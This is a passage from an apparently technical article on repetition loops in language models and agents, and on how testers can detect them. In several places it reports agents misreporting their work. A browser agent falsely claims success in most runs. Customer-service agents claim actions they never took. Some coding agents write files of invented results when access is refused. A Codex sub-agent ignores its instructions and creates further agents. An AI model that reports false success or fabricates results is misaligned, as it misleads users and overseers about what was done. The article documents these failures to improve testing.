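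The usual temperature formula then gives the chance of going back at other temperatures. The last column assumes that each choice is independent and has the same probabilities.

| Temperature | Chance of going back | Average number of steps back before a step forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | No step forward |

A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop but doesn't help it choose the correct step forward, and four of the five forward steps are still wrong.

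Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network to walk through simple mazes. In each maze, the start led to a junction with five paths, one of which ended at the goal. Each move in the training walks went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right path was hard to learn, and under greedy decoding the network mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, while guessing would have succeeded in 20%. At higher temperatures it did about as well as guessing. When the paths were shorter, the network learned the right choice and the loops disappeared.

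The other mechanism does not require a hard step. In a second kind of maze, the training walks picked one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after a dead end. The network learned to give each path roughly the correct 20% probability, but made some slightly more likely than others. In 80% of cases, the most likely path was the same on the next visit to the junction. Because greedy decoding picks the most likely path, the network repeated the same choices. It took its most-used path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of mazes. With some randomness in decoding, it reached the goal in about 99%, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

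Both patterns appear in OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers. On a problem about pairs of letters, it kept restating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing a useful new idea, but only one of the student's. On another problem, the student made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. These cases fit the two mechanisms, but the maze experiments can't establish how often each one causes loops in real models.

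### Why a loop is hard to leave

A loop usually begins at a point where the model could easily have written something else. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, trained small models to review long stories and ran one of them on the same 200 stories at several temperatures. Under greedy decoding, 29 reviews looped. At temperature 1, 25 of those 29 finished normally, but five reviews that had finished under greedy decoding looped. The story and the question mattered as well as chance. About 96% of loops began in three of the review's 14 parts, most often the part on narrative pacing.

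As a loop continued, alternatives to the repeated text became less likely. At the least certain token, the top choice typically had a probability of 39% in the first cycle and 92% in later cycles. At first, 23 of 29 loops contained a point where another token was a realistic choice, but eventually none did. Pipis and colleagues saw the same growth in certainty, and reproduced it in the maze by making one training walk in 1,000 an endless loop.

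*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows how to calculate the chance that a model escapes a loop. A loop continues only if the model picks the repeating token at every position, so its chance of continuing is the product of those tokens' probabilities. If each token in the earlier ten-token apology has a probability of 99%, the chance of 20 more apologies is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.99% per token, the chance is 98%.

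Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. With a top-p of 0.95, a token with a probability of 99% is the only one that can be sampled, so the apology is certain to continue. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They gave 11 open models texts that already contained up to 200 copies of a passage. With a top-p of 0.9, 71 to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every position in the last ten copies.

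Without top-p filtering, a model always has some chance of leaving a loop, but that chance may be too small to help. At temperature 0.6 without top-p, 53 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they reached the length limit, compared with 59 under the developer's recommended settings.

The start of a loop can be a semantic Heisenbug even though the loop, once started, continues almost deterministically. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the same prompts with eight different seeds at temperature 0.7. The smallest Gemma 4 model looped in seven of the eight runs of the constellations prompt. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight runs when asked to list the episodes of *The Wire* with its reasoning mode on, and in none with it off.

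The researchers found two of the large model's loops with one serving program, then repeated the runs with another that let them examine the model's internal calculations. Neither run looped the second time.

### Loops of numbers and loops of statements

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a test set meant to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of digits, such as long division. The other four require long chains of dependent steps, such as moving a tower of disks between pegs or working out which people in a circle are lying.

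Some outputs repeated digits (number loops) and others repeated sentences (statement loops). In models without reasoning training, 14 to 25% of outputs contained number loops and fewer than 3% contained statement loops. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 17% contained number loops and 45% contained statement loops.

At a temperature of 0.6, the total looping rate on LoopBench ranged from 15 to 62% for open reasoning models. It ranged from 5 to 23% for models that Duan and colleagues tested through providers' services with default settings. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, were at the low end, with 5 to 7%. Most of the same models looped rarely or never on AIME problems, so the LoopBench rates don't indicate how often an ordinary user would see a loop.

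Some number loops may also be correct answers. The rule counts more than 500 tokens of repeating digits as a loop, on the grounds that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one published example requires 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer ends in 700 zeros, so the rule would count it as a loop for any model that writes one digit per token.

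Duan and colleagues measured the randomness of the model's choice of each token by its entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. In the cases they examined, the entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning and fell almost to zero when the text began to repeat. One likely reason is that the model's attention concentrates on the most recent text, so repetition there makes further repetition more likely.

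Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping outputs into 200 groups according to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. The outputs began to repeat in meaning, cycling through the same few groups, before any sentence recurred word for word. Many of these sentences began with "But" or "Wait" and introduced another attempt at a problem the model had failed to solve. A detector that compares only words will miss this stage.

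### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size. Grouping the models by family and separating the two kinds of loop removes most of the disagreement.

| Model | AIME at temperature 0 (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench statement loops (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench number loops |
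|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% | 45% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Not tested | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | Not tested | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | Not tested | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | Not tested | 4% | 26% |

Within both families, larger models had fewer statement loops, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Number loops did not follow this pattern. In Qwen3 they became more common with size, so the total number of loops hardly changed. Size is also a poor guide to looping across families, because the models had different training. One 8-billion-parameter model looped on 15% of LoopBench problems, while the largest model in the table's first family looped on 50%.

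Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to the open models, while Pipis and colleagues used none. Together with the different definitions, this may explain why the 7B model looped in 49% of AIME answers in one study but in only 17% in the other, even at a temperature of 0.1.

A third result supports the finding that larger models within a family loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) looked only at failed attempts on AIME 2025, and counted a loop when the model kept resuming from a point it had already found to be wrong. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 52% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With random sampling, the shares were 48% and 38%.

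### An early warning before the words repeat

Because the meaning repeats first, a program that reads the hidden states might predict a statement loop. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence *i* a score *x*ᵢ, which is positive when the sentence resembles text from a loop. One suspicious sentence proves little, so they add up the scores with the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method:

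*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*).

Here *r* is the average score of normal text. The sum grows when scores are above *r*, shrinks when they are below it, and never falls below zero. The program raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold *h* for several sentences in a row. In this invented example, *r* is −1, *h* is 3, and the alarm requires three sentences.

| Sentence | Score *x* | *x* − *r* | Sum *S* | Sentences in a row above 3 |
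|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 3: alarm |

Sentence 3 cancels the high score of sentence 2. The run of moderately high scores from sentence 4 onwards triggers the alarm.

On eight models, the method predicted 64–76% of statement loops before the words began to repeat, on average 37–51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal outputs. Without the requirement of several sentences in a row, it caught a few more loops, but the false alarm rate rose to 40–62%.

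This false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. The test sets had about as many loops as normal outputs, but in most applications loops are much rarer. If 5% of outputs loop, and a detector catches 75% of them but gives false alarms on 30% of the rest, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. The choice of *r* may contribute to the false alarms, because normal scores that vary around their own average can add up to a large sum in a long text.

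Stopping every suspicious output would therefore discard many good outputs. Duan and colleagues instead insert an instruction to conclude and answer. For the 7B model in the table above, 88% of looping outputs then finished their reasoning, compared with 80% when the instruction came only after visible repetition. Waiting for visible repetition is nearly as effective and avoids most of the false alarms. It also works with closed models, whose hidden states customers can't read. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were correct.

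### What temperature does to the failure rate

Lowering the temperature is a common way to make tests more repeatable, but it can make loops more frequent and more persistent. Duan and colleagues ran the open models at three temperatures and adjusted the filters that remove unlikely tokens.

| Model and type of loop | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statements | 61% | 45% | 4% |
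| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, numbers | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B, statements | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B, numbers | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, statements | 33% | 13% | 9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, numbers | 20% | 28% | 39% |

A higher temperature removed most statement loops but left many number loops. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops became more common, so a tester can't assume that extra randomness will help.

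Setting the temperature to zero also does not reliably reproduce a loop seen at a higher temperature. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, nine reviews looped at temperature 1, and only four of these also looped at temperature zero. The other five were normal, and 25 new loops appeared on stories that had caused none at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't fix its cause. In one version of Pipis and colleagues' maze, the network at temperature 1 reached the goal in 72% of cases, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The real student models also wrote longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures, even when they no longer looped.

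Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, suggests that loops have distorted the usual advice on temperature. Developers often recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models, partly to let them explore. One of Liquid AI's small models scored better as the temperature rose, but after the company trained the loops out of it, it scored best at low temperatures. Randomness had helped mainly by preventing loops, at least for the models in that test.

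### Repetition penalties

Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that the text already contains. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once from each of these tokens, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance. A third kind, often just called "repetition penalty", divides positive logits by a factor such as 1.1 and multiplies negative ones by it.

A fixed penalty is often too weak to stop an established loop. Suppose the next token of the apology has a probability of 99.9%, which makes it 999 times as likely as all other tokens together. A fixed penalty of 1, subtracted from its logit, divides this ratio by *e* to give 367, which is still a probability of 99.7%. A frequency penalty grows with each apology. At 0.5 per appearance, it reduces the probability to 87% after ten appearances and to 4% after 20, if none of the alternatives has appeared before.

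When llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, applies a frequency penalty, it counts only the last 64 tokens by default. A token that occurs once per ten-token apology appears at most seven times in that window, so its probability never falls below about 97%. With a top-p of 0.95, the apology would repeat forever. In Chen and Wang's experiments, a frequency penalty over 64 tokens left 56 to 99% of passages locked in repetition for ten of the 11 models. The same penalty over the whole text left none locked.

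Models are especially prone to loops when generating structured output. In Chen and Wang's tests, prompts for JSON, tables and similar formats led to loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 16% of Llama 3.1 8B's, compared with 0% and 7% for ordinary prose. Constrained decoding doesn't solve this, because a list can repeat the same valid record indefinitely.

DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), a widely used repetition penalty, grows exponentially with the length of the passage that the next token would repeat. To protect formatting, it doesn't match passages across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. JSON contains such characters every few tokens, so the penalty never becomes large. Under DRY, 61% of locked passages stayed locked when the longest stretch between these characters was six tokens, but only 0.2% did when it was eight.

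Chen and Wang's remedy adds to DRY a count of how many times the same continuation has already occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 looped to the length limit with DRY alone and none with the added count. The new penalty still interferes when a user asks for exact repetition. DRY reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, probably because calculations constantly reuse expressions. Using the count without DRY's length rule avoided this loss, and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped to the limit.

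Strong repetition penalties can also cause other failures. Lazaridis and colleagues set a penalty of 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model and asked it for a program in Rust. The penalty made the correct `writeln!` less likely after its first use, and the model wrote the nonexistent `writable!` instead. In 22 of 30 runs, the code became steadily worse until it reached the length limit. A penalty of 1.15 did no visible damage in this test. An agent that has to repeat field names or order numbers exactly could have similar trouble, so a tester should record the penalty among the conditions *C*.

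### Training models not to loop

Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, tries to stop loops where they begin. It collects looping outputs and finds the first token of the first repetition in each. It then trains the model to prefer other tokens that the model had considered plausible at that point. On difficult mathematics and programming prompts, the loop rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, it fell from 22.9% to 1%. Both models also scored better on benchmarks, because loops less often kept them from reaching an answer.

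The most common token at the start of a loop was "the", with 11% of cases, while "Wait" accounted for under 3%. Banning a few suspicious words would therefore achieve little. When Liu and colleagues suppressed a phrase that often occurred in their loops, the number of looping reviews fell only from 29 to 26. Continuing Liquid AI's training for too long made the models worse and often created new loops.

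In an earlier model, the rate of looping depended heavily on the stage of training. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from Liquid AI, reports that 15.7% of outputs looped midway through training. The rate fell to 4.3% after a stage that taught the model to prefer good answers to looping ones, and to 0.4% after reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition. Developers of larger models now train against looping too. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters, all of which received anti-loop training similar to Liquid AI's.

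Lazaridis and colleagues edited trained models directly. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, reversing the effect of one neuron stopped the loops on the prompts that the researchers had used to find it. On new prompts and seeds, edits to all four models reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. When the researchers allowed longer outputs, the two larger models sometimes generated thousands of tokens of self-corrections about facts that they apparently couldn't recall and that the edits couldn't supply.

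## Agents that repeat the same actions

In an action loop, an agent repeats the same or equivalent actions over several steps without making progress. Each output may be short and well formed, so a length limit that would end a text loop has no effect. The harness is part of every cycle, so its design can help sustain or end the loop.

### Why a failed call makes the same call likelier

Suppose the refund agent passes "order 4417" as the order number, and the payment system rejects the call because it accepts only "4417". The harness adds the call and the error message to the context. The message should help the model avoid the mistake, but the model can also copy the faulty call.

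Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which influence is stronger in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On average, the probability of the call that had just failed, among four candidate calls, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding never produced the failing call before the attempt, but repeated it token for token in 19% of cases afterwards.

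To separate the two influences, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Let *a* be the failed call, *C* the context before it, *C*ₙ the context with the call and the neutral message, and *C*ₑ the context with the call and the error. Then

ln P(*a* | *C*ₑ) − ln P(*a* | *C*) = [ln P(*a* | *C*ₙ) − ln P(*a* | *C*)] + [ln P(*a* | *C*ₑ) − ln P(*a* | *C*ₙ)].

The left bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the context, and the right bracket is the effect of marking the call as failed. For the largest model, the left bracket was 11.67 and the right was 2.24. If the model had used the error message well, the right bracket would have been strongly negative. Across the models, the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase. In a second test, the models repaired programs, and error messages made the faulty program slightly less likely, but copying had a far stronger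 effect.

After a call had failed twice, its probability was about 28 times as high as after one failure, and after three failures it was about 56 times as high (geometric averages). Larger models copied less than smaller ones from the same family. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the models in most commercial agents.

A loop can also start without an error. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a developer describes a model that kept calling a tool with the same arguments even though the tool had responded each time. The loop was rare but deterministic, with the temperature set to zero and a fixed seed.

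### Two loops from bug reports

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two typical cases in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, a study of bug reports. In issue 5629 of Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, a user asked the agent to change a file. Its `replace` tool swaps old text for new text, and the old text must match part of the file exactly. It didn't match, so the tool reported 0 occurrences. The agent read the file again, tried another edit with the same problem, and repeated this until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session.

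Reece (2025) quotes the same agent apologizing during a similar loop. The agent correctly blamed "exact string matching" and proposed to rewrite the whole file instead, so a model can describe the problem and still be stuck. A common cause of mismatches is an outdated copy of the file in the context. In the GitHub issue *edit tool*, anandgupta42 counted 236 such failures in one day with a similar tool, and attributed them to earlier edits and to programs that reformat files after the model has read them. An outdated copy can't fully explain issue 5629, because the agent kept rereading the file.

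The model contributed to this loop by supplying text that wasn't in the file. The harness required an exact match, returned an error that didn't show what the file contained at that point, and allowed further attempts. A harness that stopped at the first bad argument would have crashed instead of looping, as LangChain did in 11 of 12 such reports.

Codex issue 13491 concerns OpenAI's coding agent, which can create sub-agents to do parts of a task. The main agent created a sub-agent using a setting that copies the main agent's context to it. The harness added an instruction for the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its task. The sub-agent ignored this instruction, behaved as if it were the main agent, and created its own sub-agents, which could do the same.

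According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex creates a new agent only when the user explicitly asks for one. The model therefore failed to follow its instructions, but the harness had given it a tool for creating agents and a long history in which its role was to delegate work. A Codex prompt, *You are the Root Agent*, says that a sub-agent with a copied context may see both roles' instructions, and that the main agent's instructions remain the "governing system-level rules". If the failing version used this wording, the sub-agent's instructions were ambiguous. A harness could avoid the problem by giving sub-agents only the context they need, or by withholding the tool for creating agents from them.

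### Searching source code for unbounded loops

Developers can look for some loops before they run an agent. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for such paths in Python code without running it. It supports eight popular agent frameworks, and works in three stages:

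1. Translate the code into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This includes connections that a framework makes behind the scenes, such as passing a tool's result back to the model.
2. Build a graph of these parts and find its cycles.
3. Report a cycle if it can repeatedly reach an action that costs money or enlarges the stored data, and no effective limit covers it.

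The limit has to apply to the cycle itself. If an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent, a limit of ten turns inside the agent doesn't restrict how many times the evaluator calls it. An exit condition that depends on the model's output doesn't guarantee that the loop will end, either. The LiteRAG project, for example, asked a model for a plan and repeated the request until the program could parse the answer. The loop would normally end after one or two attempts, but it would run forever if the model always broke the format.

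Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 repositories of agent software. The graph analysis found 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74 reports. The researchers read the code for each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had limits that were hard to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Most of the confirmed loops could run up unlimited costs for model calls.

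The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but IAL-Scan probably missed some loops. When Hou and colleagues checked the extra reports from two simpler methods, they found seven more real failures. Two repeat runs of the filtering kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. None of these numbers measures how often agents loop in practice, because a path without a limit may never repeat more than once or twice.

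Static analysis also cannot determine whether repeated actions achieve anything. Whether a second search is useful, for example, depends on what the queries and results mean, which the source code doesn't contain. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude repetition without progress when the code alone doesn't reveal it. Gemini-CLI's loop had an iteration limit, so an analyser of this kind would classify it as bounded, even though the agent could waste every step up to the limit.

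### Detecting a loop while the agent runs

A harness can check for loops at run time with a few lines of code. The second and third checks below use a hash, a short value that is the same for identical inputs and almost certainly different for different inputs.

```
STEP LIMIT (maximum N)
  before each tool call:
    n = n + 1
    if n > N: stop

REPEATED CALL (window W, limit k)
  before each tool call:
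    h = hash(tool name, arguments in sorted order)
    if h occurs k - 1 times in the last W hashes: intervene
    store h

UNCHANGED STATE (limit U)
  after each tool call:
    s = hash(outside records, set of distinct results so far)
    if s equals the previous s: u = u + 1
    otherwise: u = 0
    if u = U: intervene
```

The step limit stops every loop eventually, but a limit high enough for long tasks allows a lot of waste. Sorting each call's arguments before counting repeats, as Gumaan did, catches repeated calls that list the same arguments in a different order. The state check has to include tool results as well as outside records, because an agent that reads ten different files makes progress without changing anything. The check should ignore timestamps, which would make every result look new.

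The table applies the last two checks to two invented runs of the refund agent, with *W* = 10, *k* = 3 and *U* = 2. In one run, the agent searches the shop's policy with reworded queries, and in the other it waits for the payment system to process a refund.

| Call | Result | Identical calls, including this one | Calls without a change (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_policy("broken mug refund")` | Refund policy | 1 | 0 |
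| `search_policy("refund for a broken mug")` | Refund policy | 1 | 1 |
| `search_policy("mug arrived broken")` | Refund policy | 1 | 2: intervene |
| | | | |
| `get_refund_status("4417")` | Pending | 1 | 0 |
| `get_refund_status("4417")` | Pending | 2 | 1 |
| `get_refund_status("4417")` | Would have been "accepted" | 3: intervene | Not reached |

Hashing the calls misses the redundant searches because every query has a different hash. The state check detects that the searches keep returning the same policy. In the case of the status calls, hashing stops the agent just before the answer arrives. The state check alone would have allowed the third call, but it would have intervened if that call had also returned "pending". A harness should therefore treat status checks separately, for example by requiring a pause between them and setting a maximum waiting time.

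The state check misses repeated actions that change the state. If the agent keeps issuing the same refund, the shop's records change every time, so *u* stays at zero. The repeated-call check would intervene, but with *k* = 3 the customer would already have received two refunds, so *k* should be 2 for payments. In a case like the Codex one, where each agent may create only one other agent, the harness has to count calls across all the agents in a run.

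### Helping an agent leave a loop

Once a harness has detected a loop, it can stop the run or try to get the agent to do something else. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the second approach. It uses an open model with 30 billion parameters to analyse genetic data in 16 steps. When the model repeated an identical tool call, the harness told it to stop using tools and write the summary that ends each step. The harness did this 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached the limit of 200 calls.

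Of the 12 steps where the loop ended, eight succeeded and four failed. Guo and colleagues compared runs with and without the message only on an artificial program that they had written to loop until it received the message, so some of the real loops might have ended without it. In six other cases, the model used all 200 of its calls although the required files were already complete. The harness checked the files and recorded each step as successful.

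Gumaan compared several ways of preventing repetition in a 500-million-parameter model. The model used greedy decoding and attempted 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
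| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call, but blocks its exact text in later outputs | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt worked worst. It restored the context that had produced the failure, so greedy decoding produced the same call again, whereas random sampling could produce a different one. Blocking the failed text reduced repetition most reliably but solved no additional tasks. Telling the model not to repeat calls raised the success rate, but its effect on repetition could not be distinguished from chance.

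Larger models can have the opposite problem and fail to repeat a call when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the right response to a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, was to repeat the call. When the error appeared in the ordinary tool message, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. A harness that discourages all repetition would make this worse.

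Woo and colleagues varied how the harness reported the error. In one version, it removed the failed call and its result, then added a note to the user's earlier message that described the failure and gave a sentence of advice. In another, it kept the failed call and its result and put the same note in a new user message after them. Both versions usually helped the models retry or correct a call.

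The versions differed greatly when the error was permanent, such as a refusal of access, and the agent should have stopped. Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases without intervention, in 2% when the harness removed the failed exchange, and in 100% when the harness kept the exchange and added a new message. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B never stopped in 60 trials with the exchange removed, even when "Do not call any tool again" was added. Across the other models, the average difference was close to zero, so this result shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

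This finding seems to conflict with Gumaan's, where removing the failed call's text reduced repetition. But the note Woo and colleagues used still listed the tool's name and arguments, while Gumaan's description left out the arguments. The studies also used models of different sizes, and neither tested the other's format.

Woo and colleagues then built the version with a new message into a serving program that automatically detects and classifies errors. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, success after visible errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. A second benchmark showed no measurable gain. In a small test, a coding agent run with two different models was refused access by a data service. Without the new message, the two models sent an average of 7.7 and 3.8 requests, and in a third to a half of runs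 they wrote a file of invented results. With it, they made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. All the experiments used greedy decoding, so the effect under random sampling is unknown.

### When repeated actions do damage

Woo and colleagues warn that advice to retry is safe only for calls that can run twice without harm. A repeated search mainly wastes time and money, but a repeated refund pays the customer again. A single retry can cause this if the first refund went through but its confirmation was lost.

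*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services that lost, delayed or duplicated requests. When a request had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was delayed, they duplicated it in 56%. A refund agent, for example, would check, find no refund and issue another, and then the original request would arrive. If the agent doesn't know the longest possible delay, checking can't rule out a duplicate.

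The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent or harness attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key, so a retry with the same key has no further effect. When every tool that changed something accepted these keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had omitted the key at first or changed it on the retry. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so a tester has to check the service's records to find duplicates.

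Idempotency keys prevent duplicates but don't show the agent what happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of a harness while introducing faults such as program crashes and lost replies. A separate record at the target system showed which actions had taken place. The full harness recorded each action before sending it, used idempotency keys, and checked the target's records after a crash. Across 200 crashes and replayed requests, it repeated no action, while each of three simpler versions repeated an action in 117 cases.

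Xu then turned off only the check of the target's records. The harness still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 crashes that came just after an action. The full harness resolved all 100. Without the check, the shop's customer would have the money while the agent still listed the refund as unresolved.

How much a duplicate matters also depends on the action. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions always repeated new alerts and ticket updates, but never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target system first checked that the case still had its old status. A repeated ticket update may leave the ticket unchanged, so Xu's counts don't measure harm directly. Xu also built the target system and reused only 24 cases, so the rates in real services could be very different.

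Protection slowed the full harness to about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. The full harness also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so when Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

If the shop built the key from the order number and the amount, a looping agent could not refund the same mug twice. But if the customer later reported that the other $12 mug was also broken, the payment system would treat that refund as a duplicate and not pay it. The key therefore has to identify the particular mug or complaint and stay the same whenever the agent retries.

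## Recognising a failure in a single run

To count failures, a tester needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a run passed or failed. For ordinary programs, the oracle often compares the output with one expected output. This works badly for agents because many different outputs can be right. Huo and colleagues call correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued". The refund agent may write "I've refunded $12 for the broken mug" on one run and "Your $12 is on its way" on the next. A test that requires the exact words of the first reply will reject the second. It will also accept a run in which the agent writes the expected sentence but never issues the refund.

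### Crashes and the agent's own report

A crash is the easiest failure to notice, but few reported bugs in agent software show up as crashes. Zhu and colleagues compared 1,000 bug reports from four agent frameworks with earlier research on deep-learning frameworks, the software developers use to build neural networks. Only 5.5% of the agent bugs showed up as crashes, compared with 51.4% of the deep-learning bugs. One reason is that agent frameworks continue after some errors with a wrong or incomplete result. Most of the agent bugs were in the code around the model or in how developers used it, so the figures don't measure how often a model's own mistakes cause crashes. However, a model's mistake can also go through without a crash, as when it issues a refund of 12 cents in error.

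The agent's own report is not much more reliable. One developer ran a browser agent on four small web tasks with two models, 20 times for each combination. After each of the 160 runs, a program checked the web page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. In 91 runs, the agent reported success without having done the task. It never reported a failure, and five other runs reached the step limit without a conclusion.

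The rate of false success reports depended heavily on the task. Both models passed every login test, but falsely reported success in 38 of 40 runs of a counting task. When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, one of the models reported this in 18 of 20 runs. In separate tests, a third model often logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked it. This logged the model out, but it still reported success.

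Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same problem in a much larger set of runs, 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action that it had not. The share was 45% for an airline and 47% for a shop, but only 3% for a telephone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

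### Seven kinds of check

The table lists the main oracles roughly in order of cost, with examples from the refund agent.

| Oracle | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and schema validator | A missing brace | A refund of 12 cents |
| Assertions on tool calls | A refund of 12 cents, or a voucher instead of a refund | An accepted refund that never reaches the shop's records |
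| Final state of the world | A promised refund that the agent never issued | A correct refund issued without a required policy check |
| Properties that must hold on every run | Refunds that exceed the price of the order | A refund of 12 cents |
| Comparison across reworded inputs | A refund that changes when the customer rephrases the complaint | The same wrong refund for every wording |
| Model as judge | A reply that blames the customer | A confident message about a refund that never happened |
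| Human review | A problem that nobody had thought to check for | A rare failure in a run that nobody read |

Parsers and validators take almost no compute to run on every output, but a badly designed parser can hide a failure. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. One of its parsers identified fields by their line number. When the model left out a line, every later field moved up, and users received messages with a separator as the title. Wu fixed this by identifying fields by name.

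Assertions on tool calls are rules that a program applies to the trace. For the broken mug, a test could require exactly one call to `issue_refund`, with order 4417 and an amount of 1200. This also catches repeated refunds. But if the test specifies the whole sequence of calls, it will reject a run in which the agent sensibly looks up the order first.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such assertions with mocking, which replaces the model's replies with prepared ones. Mocking makes a test repeatable and helps find faults in the harness, but it can't reveal an intermittent failure of the model, because the model never runs.

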